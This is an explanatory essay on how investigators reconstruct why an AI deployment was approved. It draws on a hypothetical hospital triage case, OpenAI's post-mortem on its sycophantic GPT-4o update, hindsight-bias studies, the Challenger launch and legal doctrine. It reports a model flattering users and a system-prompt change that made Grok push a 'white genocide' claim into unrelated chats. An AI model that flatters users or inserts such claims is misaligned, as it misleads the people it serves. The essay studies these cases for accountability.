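# Reconstructing why an AI deployment was approved after something goes wrong

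## Approval decisions and the investigations that follow

An approval decision, also called a go/no-go decision in the industry, is the decision to release or deploy an AI model or a system built on one. If the system later causes harm, a regulator, a court, a hospital's safety office or the company itself may want to know why someone judged it fit. Reconstruction means using the surviving evidence to work out what the deciders knew, how they weighed it and why they went ahead. The most useful evidence is usually a decision record, which is any document from the time that shows the decision, who made it, the evidence they had and the reasons they gave.

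When one organisation buys a system from another, investigators have at least two approvals to examine. The supplier's release decision is to offer the system at all, and the customer's adoption decision is to use it in a particular place for a particular job. These decisions rest on different evidence, and different people hold the records. A supplier can be right to release a model that is still a bad choice for an emergency department. The two decisions are easy to confuse because a customer may rely on the supplier's testing and do little of its own.

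In a hypothetical case, a hospital approves an AI assistant for emergency triage, the sorting of patients by how urgently they need care. It does so on 5 February 2029, after 300 test conversations in which the assistant gave no dangerous advice. On 10 March 2030, a patient comes to harm after the assistant has advised on the case. The supplier retires that version of the assistant in June, and the hospital receives a complaint on 20 November, more than 21 months after the approval and more than eight months after the harm. The hospital knows when it approved the assistant and what test it relied on, but it may know very little about the supplier's earlier decision to offer the assistant.

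### What there is to approve

"The assistant" is a loose name for what the hospital approved. Its core is a language model, which consists of parameters, the numbers (often billions of them) that training adjusts. A checkpoint is a saved copy of those numbers at one point in training. Two copies of the same checkpoint can behave quite differently, because behaviour also depends on the configuration: the filters that block some inputs and outputs, the tools the model can call, the sampling settings that control how much chance affects its choice of words, and the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the operator places before the user's words. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) describes how, in May 2025, a change to the system prompt of Grok, xAI's chatbot, led it to bring up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations.

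A careful release therefore identifies more than the checkpoint. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026), the technical report on a model whose parameters anyone can download, lists what its developers recorded: identifiers for the checkpoint and the tokenizer (which splits text into the units a model reads), the template that formats conversations for the model, the exact version of the evaluation code, and the text-generation settings. The developers advise anyone who deploys the model to log most of this for incident analysis, along with the quantization, meaning how coarsely the deployer has rounded the parameters to save memory.

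Evaluations and logs are easy to confuse. An evaluation is a test of a model's abilities or behaviour, before or after release, such as the hospital's 300 conversations. A log is an automatic record of a system's inputs, outputs and other events that grows as people use the system. The log of 10 March 2030, if anyone kept it, may show what the assistant told the patient or the patient's carers, but it cannot have influenced an approval given thirteen months earlier.

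### From candidate to release

Companies differ in the details, but a release usually starts with a candidate checkpoint, which goes through evaluations, expert testing, review and sign-off before a staged rollout and monitoring. After OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model that flattered users, it published *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which describes most of these steps unusually plainly.

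OpenAI's engineers test many small changes to training separately, then combine them into one updated model, which becomes the candidate for deployment. This process leaves a saved checkpoint and a change log. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) suggests that an auditor can use the checkpoint to verify cryptographically that the deployed version is the one that went through safety evaluation. Without that match, good test results may have come from a different model.

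Evaluation scores are hard to interpret years later unless the record also covers the test material and its limits. An investigator who finds a poor score also needs to know what consequences the company's rules attached to it, because approving the deployment anyway may not have broken any rule. In May 2025, for example, OpenAI described its safety evaluations, which mostly concerned harm by malicious users, as "blocking", meaning that a failure could stop a launch. It used its evaluations of hallucination and deception more to track general progress, though it promised in the same document to tighten this practice.

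Expert testing leaves less consistent records. At OpenAI, experienced staff spend time with each new model in what they call "vibe checks", which the company says involve "an element of judgment and taste". A tester's unease about a model goes unrecorded unless somebody writes it down. People inside and outside the company also red-team the most advanced models and risky new kinds of product, deliberately attacking the model to find its weaknesses. This normally produces a report of the attacks and the model's responses. OpenAI then tries the candidate on a small number of users in an A/B test, comparing ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. The resulting aggregate statistics may contain little information about any single bad conversation.

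Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, set out a procedure for its risk reports in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect in February 2026. In-house experts draft the report, and separate internal reviewers look for gaps and weak methods. The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on the report and on any deployment that depends on it. They then send their decision, the report and the internal feedback to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose the same risks anyway, the board and the trust must explicitly approve the report.

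In principle, this is close to ideal for reconstruction because the reviewers' criticisms are kept with the decision. But Anthropic issues these reports every three to six months, not for each model, so the reasoning behind a given release may be in another document, such as the system card, a public account of a model's testing. Anthropic also amended the policy three times between the start of April and the end of May 2026, so an investigator has to find the version in force on the day of the decision.

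A smaller firm can use a much simpler approval process. *A Practical SAFE-AI Framework for Small and Medium-Sized Enterprises* (2025), written for developers of medical AI, recommends holding a formal meeting where everyone involved agrees on whether the work is "good enough" to deploy, and formally documenting it. That record would be the obvious first document for an investigator to request.

The supplier then opens the system to some users before others in a staged rollout. The rollout records cover the dates, user groups and live configuration at each stage. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) points out that an auditor can use such records to tell whether a contested outcome occurred in a limited pilot, a partial rollout or full deployment. The stage matters because an approval for a pilot is a much weaker claim about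 safety than an approval for everyone. Monitoring produces logs, alerts and incident reports for as long as the system runs, though automated monitoring misses a lot. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of incidents in generative AI cloud services in which 38.3% of cases were reported by people rather than automated monitors. In the triage example, too, the hospital learns of the problem from a complaint.

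In practice, Ojewale and colleagues say, organisations often cannot reconstruct which version was live, who approved it or why particular changes were made, because the details are scattered across experiment trackers, configuration files and email threads, or were never recorded. Their examples are invented scenarios, so their claim about how common the problem is is best read as informed opinion. The large developers' formal frameworks are a partial exception. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), eleven other companies have frameworks similar to Anthropic's.

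But those frameworks concern catastrophe. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet legal requirements in California and the EU, covers risks of severe harm, such as a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. Harm to one patient in an emergency department is far smaller than that. OpenAI does test its models' answers to health questions, so the supplier may have relevant records, but its most careful documents are unlikely to contain much about triage.

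The customer has its own shorter sequence, as in a scenario from Ojewale and colleagues that closely resembles the triage case. A health system considers an assistant that drafts notes of patients' visits. Its clinical leadership and an informatics committee read evaluation reports, approve a limited rollout in adult primary care, and require in writing that clinicians check every draft. When follow-up care later goes wrong, the vendor has the records of training data and test criteria, while the hospital has the records showing which version ran in which unit, with what settings and under whose approval. An investigation needs both sets. Under *AI-GRACE* (2026), a framework for organisations that adopt AI agents, the adopter should record why it relied on the system by linking risk decisions, versions, tests and approvals to what happened afterwards.

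### The investigator's four questions

For either decision, the supplier's or the hospital's, the investigator has four things to find out:

1. What exactly did they approve?
2. Who had the authority to approve it?
3. What did they know at the time?
4. Why did they think it was enough?

An account of exactly what was approved has to name a checkpoint, a configuration, and a use. Ojewale and colleagues recommend that every approval record state the intended scope, any conditions, and any waivers, which are permissions to depart from a standard control. If the hospital approved the assistant as an aid to nurses, but by March 2030 it was advising patients directly, then the approval did not cover the use that preceded the harm. The decision to investigate is a later one, which may never have reached a committee. The supplier may also have changed the model while the use stayed the same. NTIA's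 *AI System Documentation* (2024), part of a US government report on AI accountability, reports one commenter's advice that deployers record what they deployed and what changed between development and deployment. Changes made after deployment, during the thirteen months of use, matter just as much.

A signature on an approval may not show who had the authority to decide. In the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees those decisions. (In August 2026, Constantin reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting this framework.) Someone who reads only the advisers' memo could mistake a recommendation for a decision. In a hospital, someone could similarly confuse the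 role of a committee that reviews new technology with that of the executive who can refuse it.

The people who approve a deployment know less than their organisation as a whole. If a worrying test result stayed on an engineer's laptop and never reached them, it played no part in their decision, although the failure to pass it on may be the inquiry's most important finding. This is why Gomez and colleagues want auditors to see unredacted minutes of board and risk committees, and to check whether any deployment went ahead despite unresolved safety concerns or dissent. In the hospital case, the investigator would want to know who ran the 300 conversations, what sorts of patient they covered, and whether the approving committee read any transcripts or saw only the total.

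The hardest question is why the deciders thought the evidence was enough, and answering the other questions does not settle it. An audit trail can establish that a test report was on file before the approval. But as Ojewale and colleagues concede, a sequence of events does not show that one event caused another, so the trail does not show that the report persuaded anybody. A statement of reasons written at the time would help. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI commits to documenting a justification for why a model's risks are acceptable, including foreseeable conditions under which that justification may stop holding. Those conditions are especially valuable to an investigator because they show what the deciders thought they were depending on. A more ambitious form is the safety case, a structured argument from evidence about risk, familiar from other safety-critical industries.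 OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, treats safety cases as an aspiration and applies them to the decision to continue a training run rather than the decision to release a model.

The hospital's reasoning was presumably simpler, that 300 test conversations had produced nothing dangerous. Whether that was enough depends on the failure rate the hospital was prepared to accept. An assistant that gives dangerous advice in one conversation out of 300, on average, still has about a 37% chance of giving none in 300 independent test conversations. If the file shows that someone did this calculation and judged the remaining risk tolerable because nurses would check the advice, the approval looks like a deliberate decision to accept that risk. If the file records only the number of conversations, it is hard to tell what anyone believed. *Toward Third-Party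 Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) provides an interview guide that includes a question for deployers about how they determined, from their evaluations, that a model could move to deployment. An investigator would ask nearly the same question after a failure, and it is well worth asking before one.

### Why the model gave the answer it gave

People who have suffered harm often ask first why the assistant said what it did. That is a fair question, but answering it takes different evidence from explaining why the assistant was approved. Ezell and colleagues sort the possible causes into system factors, such as training data or a badly written system prompt; contextual factors, such as an ambiguous request or a misleading web page; and what they call cognitive errors, such as overlooking a crucial input. To choose among these, an investigator needs logs of the inputs and outputs, documentation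 of the system, and information about its tools. Re-creating the incident also requires access to the same version with the same settings. In the triage case, the supplier withdrew that version five months before the complaint arrived. Even with good access, the answer may stay uncertain, because it is difficult to determine underlying causes from a system's observable behaviour, as Turri (2026) notes in *Exploring the AI Incident Documentation Practice*.

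An investigation of the approval can go ahead without that answer. Its main evidence is minutes, test reports, policies, emails and the memories of the people involved, which all remain after a supplier switches off a model. Answering one question also doesn't settle the other. A hospital can have an accident through bad luck despite thorough testing and sensible reasoning, or never have one despite approving a system on the strength of a sales demonstration.

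The two inquiries overlap on one question, whether the deciders could have foreseen the failure. Sidhu and colleagues want organisations to preserve records of safeguards, oversight structures and approval pathways alongside the technical logs, so that investigators can tell whether governance choices or gaps in procedure contributed to an incident. If the technical inquiry finds that the assistant goes wrong when a patient takes a particular medicine, the investigator can go back to the 300 test conversations and count how many of the imagined patients were taking it.

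## Reasons held at the time and explanations given later

There can be several answers to why the hospital approved its triage assistant. Suppose the minutes of 5 February 2029 give the clean result of the 300 test conversations as the reason. That is the recorded reason. But the committee's chair may have been persuaded by something nobody wrote down, that a neighbouring hospital had used the assistant for a year without trouble. That is the motivating reason, the one that actually led the chair to decide. There may also have been a published trial in which the assistant sorted patients as well as experienced nurses did. The trial would have justified the approval, but it cannot explain it, because nobody on the committee had read it.

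An after-the-fact explanation is a reason that someone first states once the outcome is known. It may be an honest report of the motivating reason, or a justification that the person found later and now sincerely remembers having held. Outsiders will find it hard to tell which. The difference matters for what the hospital does next, because if the chair was really relying on the neighbours, requiring 3,000 test conversations instead of 300 will do little to improve the next decision.

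### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's post-mortem on its sycophantic GPT-4o update is one of the fullest accounts any AI company has given of an approval it regrets. OpenAI rolled out the update on Thursday 24 and Friday 25 April 2025, and users complained almost immediately of absurd flattery. On Sunday night the company changed the system prompt as a stopgap, and on Monday it began returning everyone to an earlier version. In its first public explanation, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". The software developer and blogger Willison (2025) called that post "relatively thin". It mostly covers why the model flattered people, while the post-mortem of 2 May also covers why OpenAI released the update.

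By OpenAI's account, the evaluations it ran before launch generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. None of the evaluations measured sycophancy, although people at the company had been discussing that risk in GPT-4o for a while. OpenAI had to decide whether to withhold an update with good numbers "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". It launched the update because of the positive signals from users, and it now says this was the wrong call.

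Much of OpenAI's post-mortem is credible because it is embarrassing. A company that only wanted to protect itself would be unlikely to volunteer that its own experts had misgivings, or that it had no test for a fault explicitly discouraged in the Model Spec, its published guidelines for model behaviour. The post-mortem is therefore good evidence that the misgivings existed and that OpenAI went ahead despite them. It is weaker evidence of why OpenAI went ahead, because listening too much to users is a fairly comfortable thing to admit.

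Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, give an account slightly less favorable to OpenAI, based on New York Times interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Four employees said that users in the A/B test preferred this version, which staff called HH, and were more likely to come back to it every day. The rate of return had by then become an important measure for the product team. OpenAI does list "usage patterns" among the things its A/B tests track, but the "positive signals" it gives as its reason for launching could refer to ratings, return rates or both. Knowing which it meant would help show whether the people who approved the launch misread what was good for users or were mainly looking at growth.

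The two accounts are also hard to reconcile on what the testers said. OpenAI says that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in its hands-on testing, where some testers were more concerned about tone and style. But a member of the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone told the reporters that the team had found HH off, and three employees said that the team had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. The reporters say this happened before the launch but don't give a date for the channel. Perhaps the team raised the problem there and not in its formal test notes, or perhaps the employees, speaking months later, used a label that a vague worry only acquired afterwards. The channel's creation date and first few messages would probably settle the question.

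OpenAI also leaves out more basic facts. It writes "we decided" without saying who decided, or whether that person read the testers' comments or heard a summary. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), by four former US government technologists, asks who was accountable for authorising the release, how the update scored on the company's internal metrics and what score it needed. Some of the answers may yet come out. Engadget's *OpenAI is facing investigation from a group of state attorneys general* reports that in June 2026 state attorneys general demanded documents from OpenAI on many subjects, including sycophancy.

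OpenAI writes that, looking back, its testers "were hinting at something important". Whether anyone could have known that on 24 April depends on what testers had said about earlier updates. The company had released five major ones since putting GPT-4o into ChatGPT in May 2024. If testers usually found something slightly off and nothing came of it, their unease carried little information, but overruling them is much harder to defend if they had never said so before. To find out, an investigator would need the test notes from the launches that went well, which there is no reason to include in a post-mortem on the one that went badly.

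The complaint that OpenAI had no test for sycophancy is stronger, because the evidence for it predates the launch and does not depend on knowing how the launch turned out. The company had already told its models not to be sycophantic, and its ongoing research on emotional reliance was not yet part of the release process. Hill and Valentino-DeVries add that Anthropic had developed an evaluation for sycophancy in 2022.

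### What knowing the outcome does to a reviewer

The worry about hindsight comes from experiments as well as common sense. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff published the classic ones in 1975, and a medical journal reprinted them as Fischhoff (2003), *Hindsight ≠ foresight*. In the first, students read a passage of about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as a war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and estimated the probability of each of four outcomes. One group read only the passage. The other four groups each read an extra sentence saying that a different one of the four outcomes had happened, which was false for three of the groups.

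In one version of the Gurkha experiment, students who had not been given a result put the chance of a British victory at 33.8% on average, while students who believed that the British had won put it at 57.2%. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons, using different events and groups of students. The estimate for the reported outcome was higher in every one, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

Knowing the result also changed which facts seemed to matter. One sentence in the passage mentioned that British officers learned caution "only after sharp reverses". Students who did not know the result rated that sentence's relevance 4.28 on a seven-point scale, while students who believed the British had won rated it 5.78. For an investigator, this effect may be more dangerous than the shift in probabilities, because it affects which emails go into the report.

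Fischhoff then tried to get rid of the effect. In the second experiment, he told 80 students the "true" outcome and asked them to answer as they would have without knowing it. Their estimates were still 9.2 points too high on average. In the third, students who knew an outcome guessed how students who did not know it had answered, and they were off by 8.7 points. An investigator faces a very similar task when working out what a committee should have expected.

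These numbers are well known, but it is not clear how far to trust them. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists three attempts to repeat the work, one of which succeeded. Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, ran the second experiment again with 890 people and found a clear effect (d = 0.60, an average shift of six-tenths of a standard deviation). Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, ran it with 431 people in Brazil and found no significant difference, and only a slight effect (d = 0.12) when they pooled all their comparisons. The other failed attempt, by Pinto (2024), has a title and result so similar to Seda's that the two studies may not be independent.

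Hindsight bias is probably real but probably smaller than its reputation suggests. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991), in *The hindsight bias*, pooled 122 studies and found a small average effect (r = 0.17, or roughly d = 0.35), which varied with how familiar people were with the task.

Hindsight bias may also be easier to correct than Fischhoff's second experiment implies. *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias* reports an experiment in which people gave one estimate with hindsight and then another as if they did not know the outcome. The average fell from 58.85% to 49.22%, a drop about as large as the usual bias. Asking people for both estimates in turn seems to help in a way that telling them to ignore the outcome does not.

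Hindsight also distorts approvers' memories of what they expected. Fischhoff describes another study, in which people predicted what would happen on President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union. Weeks or months later, they remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to the events they believed had happened. In a more recent experiment, *Older and younger adults' hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes*, people's recalled expectations also moved towards the outcome they had learned, but the same people rated that outcome as less foreseeable than they had before learning it. An approver who now says "I always had doubts" or "nobody could have seen it coming" may therefore be sincere but wrong.

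*I knew it all along*, a dissertation on hindsight bias in written texts, found that the distortion in an article was directly related to its author's own bias, and that reading such an article could increase the reader's bias. This is a reason to read the pre-launch documents before the company's post-mortem, even if the post-mortem is candid.

Outcome bias is a separate problem. It is the tendency to judge a decision as worse because it turned out badly, and it can occur even when people judge the probabilities correctly. *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) reports five studies in which undergraduates read about medical decisions or monetary gambles and their results. In one case, a physician goes ahead with a heart operation that kills 8% of the patients who have it. The students understood that they had all the relevant information available to the decision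 maker, so the result added nothing to what they knew about the physician's information. They still rated the thinking as better, or the decision maker as more competent, when the outcome was good. Most of the students who were asked agreed that they should not take the outcome into account.

The first of those studies had only 20 participants. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues repeated it with 692 in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023). They showed each participant only one kind of outcome and found the bias again. FORRT lists no other replication of the original paper.

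Knowing the outcome can also sway professional reviewers. In *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991) took 21 real cases in which anaesthesia had harmed a patient and wrote a second version of each, changing only whether the injury was temporary or permanent. They asked 112 anaesthetists to rate the care. When the injury was changed from temporary to permanent, the share of "appropriate" ratings fell by 31 percentage points.

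Unlike Baron and Hershey's students, investigators rarely have all the information, so the outcome can be relevant. Suppose half of all hospital approvals are careless, and serious harm follows 10% of the careless ones and 2% of the careful ones. Then five out of every six harmful deployments began with a careless approval, and a regulator who knows only that a patient came to harm is right to be suspicious. But this inference is a substitute for knowing how the hospital decided, so the harm should add very little once the investigator has read the transcripts and the minutes.

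### Judging the decision from the file as it stood

This all suggests that the investigator should establish what evidence existed on the decision date before judging the decision. For the triage assistant, one file would hold the evidence available on 5 February 2029, including the 300 transcripts, the policies in force that day and the emails sent by then. The complaint and the log of 10 March 2030 would go in a separate file.

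Ideally, the first person to judge the closed file should not know what happened to the patient. A clinician from another hospital could read it along with several files from approvals that turned out well, and say which deployments they would have refused. This takes little effort compared with most of what an inquiry does. If everyone suitable already knows the outcome, the investigator can use Caplan and colleagues' method and rewrite the case with a harmless ending. A criticism that no longer seems fair in the rewritten version was probably a criticism of the outcome. The investigator, who knows the outcome, can also write down two estimates of the risk, one with hindsight and one as of the decision date.

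The approvers' recollections are worth having, especially about who was in the room and what they argued over. But if an approver's memory of how confident they felt conflicts with an email from the week of the decision, the email deserves more weight. If the committee had also accepted 300 clean conversations for a dozen earlier tools, it was following its normal standard, and the inquiry should ask where that standard came from.

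### Two readings of the Challenger launch

The launch of the space shuttle Challenger is probably the most closely studied go/no-go decision, and people who have read the same documents still disagree about why it went ahead. On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the contractor that made the shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch in the cold forecast for the next morning. They feared that the rubber O-rings sealing the booster joints would stiffen and let hot gas through. They wanted to wait until the O-rings were at least 53°F, their temperature on the coldest previous launch. Managers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center attacked the evidence over the telephone. Thiokol's managers asked for a break, talked among themselves, and then recommended launch. The shuttle broke up 73 seconds after liftoff, killing all seven crew members.

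The decision record from that night is a page of reasons that Joseph Kilminster, a Thiokol vice-president, signed and faxed to NASA. He conceded that colder O-rings would be harder and slower to seal, but called the temperature data inconclusive. He argued that the seals could survive three times the worst erosion seen on that earlier cold flight, and that a second O-ring would hold if the first did not. He did not mention that a few hours earlier his own engineers had recommended against launching.

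The Rogers Commission, appointed by President Reagan to investigate, gave little weight to the fax as an explanation. It concluded in June 1986 that Thiokol's managers had reversed their position at Marshall's urging and against their engineers' views "in order to accommodate a major customer". It also found that the senior NASA officials who gave the final approval had never heard about the engineers' objections, and thought it highly unlikely that these officials would have launched if they had known.

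The sociologist Diane Vaughan went through the investigation's archive for *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), including many thousands of pages of NASA documents and interview transcripts. Vaughan first suspected that managers under schedule pressure had knowingly broken safety rules, but the documents did not support this. For instance, Marshall's repeated waivers of a restriction on launching with the O-ring problem looked like evasion from outside, but NASA's rules allowed waivers and the managers had followed the procedure. Over several years, engineers and managers at both organisations had examined O-ring damage after flights, analysed it, and formally classed it as an acceptable risk. Each step made the next look reasonable, a process Vaughan called the normalization of deviance.

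The same words can support either account. Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project at Marshall, asked, "My God, Thiokol, when do you want me to launch, next April?" The question can be heard as concern only for the schedule. Vaughan reads it as an objection that a contractor wanted to invent a new temperature limit the night before a launch, based on weak data, since the engineers' own charts included a flight at 75°F on which gas had also got past an O-ring.

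Vaughan's account has an advantage as a reconstruction because most of its evidence comes from years when nobody knew which memo would matter. It is particularly strong against the claim that people knowingly gambled with the crew's lives. It is less decisive about Thiokol's private discussion that night, which nobody recorded. What we know comes from testimony after the accident, including that a senior executive told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. That fits the commission's explanation rather well. Vaughan doesn't deny that there was pressure to launch, but argues that it had become so ordinary a part of the work that people no longer noticed it, and they would not have written down a reason of that kind.

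The case also complicates the advice to limit the evidence to what existed on the decision date. The Rogers Commission compared O-ring damage with temperature across earlier flights, including those with no damage. Damage had occurred on only 3 of the 20 flights at 66°F or above, but on all 4 flights at 63°F or below. All these figures existed on 27 January, but the people on the call had compared only the flights with damage, where the pattern is much harder to see. An investigator should therefore record separately what data existed, what reached the deciders, and what anyone had worked out from it. Failing to do a simple analysis may be a serious fault, but it is a different fault from seeing the result and launching anyway.

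### The legal rule against after-the-fact reasons

American courts reviewing government agencies' decisions refuse to consider reasons offered later. The rule comes from *SEC v. Chenery* (1943). The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, had stopped a utility company's managers from benefiting on the same terms as other shareholders from shares they bought while the company was reorganising. The SEC based its order on earlier court decisions about the duties of people in positions of trust, but the Supreme Court found that those decisions did not support it. The SEC's lawyers offered other grounds, drawn from the agency's expertise, and the Court would not consider them because the SEC had not relied on them when it acted. The case went back to the agency, which reached the same result for better reasons, and the Court upheld it in 1947.

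The Court applied the rule strictly in *DHS v. Regents of the University of California* (2020). In September 2017 the acting head of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) had ended DACA, a programme that protected people from deportation if they had been brought to the United States as children, on the ground that it was unlawful. Nine months later, after a judge asked for a fuller explanation, the new head, Kirstjen Nielsen, wrote a memo that left the decision in place and added policy reasons. The Court held that the department could either explain its original reasons more fully or make a new decision with new reasons and go through the proper steps again. Nielsen had chosen to defend the old decision, so her new reasons did not count. Justice Kavanaugh disagreed, arguing that the rule exists to stop lawyers from inventing reasons in court and should not stop the head of an agency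 from supplying new ones.

The rule is useful, but its main purpose is to hold an agency accountable for what it told the public. It does not establish that the stated reasons influenced anyone, and courts are ordinarily reluctant to question officials about what they were actually thinking.

Private companies face no general rule of this kind. In a negligence case, courts usually ask whether the defendant acted with reasonable care, given what it knew or should have known. A private hospital might therefore defend its approval with an argument no one made in February 2029, as long as the facts behind it were available then. That may be a fair way to decide who pays, but an investigator can't learn from the argument why the hospital went ahead.

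Some private disputes do depend on real motives. In *McKennon v. Nashville Banner* (1995), a newspaper dismissed an employee, who then sued for age discrimination. The newspaper later discovered that she had copied confidential documents and argued that it would have dismissed her for that anyway. The Supreme Court said that the newspaper could not have been motivated by something it did not know, although the discovery could reduce what she recovered. Any investigator can use the same logic. A test run in April 2029 cannot have been a reason for approving the triage assistant, because the approval came first.

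### Do records made at the time reveal the true reasons?

The preference for old documents over new explanations rests on an argument that people seldom spell out. It needs something like these premises:

1. The deciders had reasons for approving before they approved.
2. They knew what those reasons were and could put them into words.
3. Whoever wrote the record knew the reasons of everyone whose agreement counted.
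4. The writer had no motive to give different reasons.
5. The document has survived unaltered.

If all of these conditions hold and the writer was reasonably thorough, the record contains the real reasons for the approval. But any of the conditions can fail in a document that still looks sound.

Even a record made at the time can mislead, because people who expect an audit or a lawsuit write for the auditor or the judge. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court examined a decision to ask about citizenship in the 2020 census. Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross had announced the decision in a signed, official memo, writing that the Justice Department wanted the question to help it enforce voting rights. But emails and other documents showed that Ross had wanted the question since early in his time in office, and that his staff had looked for a department willing to request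 it. The Court concluded that the reason given in the memo was contrived.

Other records from the same period, written for different readers, exposed the memo. Comparing a formal justification with such records is usually the best way to check it. A message to a colleague about a delivery date is less likely to be written to impress later readers, and an admission deserves more trust when it hurts its writer's interests. When AI companies promise to document why a model's risks are acceptable, the promise should lead to more decision records, but the people writing them will know exactly who will read them and may be less candid.

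Even so, a defensive record written before the outcome is better evidence than an explanation given afterward, because its writer can prepare for harm in general but can't tailor the reasons to the harm that actually occurs. Kilminster's fax was one-sided, but it committed Thiokol to specific claims about the second O-ring that investigators could later check. By March 1986, someone explaining the launch would have known which claims to avoid.

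Unspoken judgement is harder to deal with, because people can leave it out of the record without meaning to hide anything. OpenAI's testers could say that the model felt off but not why, and Willison thought the company's biggest mistake was to trust its metrics over their judgement. A written process tends to favour whatever people can put into words or numbers. This affects approvers too. A committee may approve a product largely because its members trust the engineer presenting it, but record the test results because that is what people normally write down.

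People can also be wrong about their own reasons at the time they make a choice. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes an experiment in which shoppers were asked to pick the best of four identical pairs of stockings. About 40% chose the pair on the far right and 12% the pair on the far left, but when asked for their reasons, nobody mentioned position. Reasons recorded immediately can therefore be sincere and still wrong, though people who spend a month reviewing a model presumably have better access to their reasoning than shoppers making a trivial choice.

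Group decisions pose a different problem because they may have no single true reason. Suppose three members of the hospital's committee vote on the triage assistant. The first thinks the 300 test conversations prove it safe. The second thinks the test is worthless but expects nurses to catch any bad advice. The third trusts neither the test nor the nurses, but votes yes because patients are already coming to harm in a six-hour queue. The vote is unanimous, yet each reason would have lost by two votes to one. If the secretary then writes that the committee approved the assistant because of its testing, the minutes will record the decision correctly but give a reason that two of the three members did not hold.

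The test persuaded only one of the three members, so an investigator who accepts that minute as written will spend months on the quality of a test that didn't decide the other two votes. The investigator would do better to ask each member separately what would have changed their vote, and to check the answers against anything they wrote before the meeting. For example, the member who was counting on the nurses may have asked in an email how many would be on shift.

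## Records of who approved a model and on what evidence

An approval usually leaves several records, written by different people for different purposes. For the triage assistant, these might be a signed form in the contracts office, a few lines in the committee's minutes, a ticket in the IT department's queue and messages between the people who ran the tests. Each kind of record is good evidence of some things and poor evidence of others, so even if all of them are genuine, the investigator may be unable to answer the main question from them.

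| Record | Good evidence of | Often leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Decision memo | The case that somebody put to the deciders, and the risks it mentioned | Whether they read it, and whether they agreed for its reasons |
| Minutes | Who met, when, what was on the agenda and what they resolved | How the argument went and who had doubts |
| Signed approval | Who accepted responsibility, for what and on what date | What the signer knew |
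| Risk report | Which tests the company ran and how it interpreted them | Whether the deciders saw the final version before they decided |
| Launch ticket (an entry in the software engineers use to track a release) | When each team marked its check as complete, and when the release went out | Whether anyone did the work behind the tick |
| Chat message | What one person knew or thought at a particular minute | Whether that person was guessing, joking or repeating someone else |

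The dates in a launch ticket are particularly useful because software usually adds them automatically. If the hospital's executive signed the form on 5 February but the ticket shows that patients could use the assistant from 2 February, the executive approved something staff had already launched. Chat messages are useful because people write them quickly and for a colleague, but they often lack context. "Legal is fine with it" might mean that a lawyer gave considered advice, or that somebody asked one in passing.

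### Did the rules require a review, and did it end in approval?

A claim that a model skipped its safety review could mean that nobody reviewed it, that the reviewers met but reached no decision, or that they refused to approve it and the company went ahead anyway. Each of these accusations needs different evidence.

An investigator needs the policy in force on the day, plus evidence that it covered this model and this use, to show that the rules required a review. Showing that the review took place requires traces of the event itself, such as the papers the reviewers received or a list of who attended. Showing that it ended in approval requires a decision, preferably one with a date, a scope and any conditions attached. Investigators can easily mistake evidence of one of these for evidence of the next. For example, if the minutes of a January 2029 meeting record that the hospital's committee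 "considered" the triage assistant and asked the project team to come back with more data, the committee reviewed the assistant but did not approve it.

The date of approval also matters, because a company can truthfully say that its safety committee approved a model even if it did so a month after the first users tried it.

### The Deployment Safety Board and GPT-4

Three disputes of this kind have concerned the Deployment Safety Board (DSB) that OpenAI shares with Microsoft, its partner and a major investor. In a paper for the UK's AI Safety Summit, Microsoft (2023) wrote that the companies established the board's processes in 2021 and agreed on capability thresholds that trigger a review before a model's first release or a later deployment. Staff prepare detailed papers for the board on how they identified, measured and managed the risks. Microsoft added that the companies had used the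 process on several models, including GPT-4.

This is good evidence that the process existed and that GPT-4 went through it at some point. But Microsoft did not disclose the thresholds, or the date or result of the GPT-4 review. In August 2024, the Office of Senator Warren (2024) was still asking OpenAI what the threshold was, how the board made decisions and who could veto a release.

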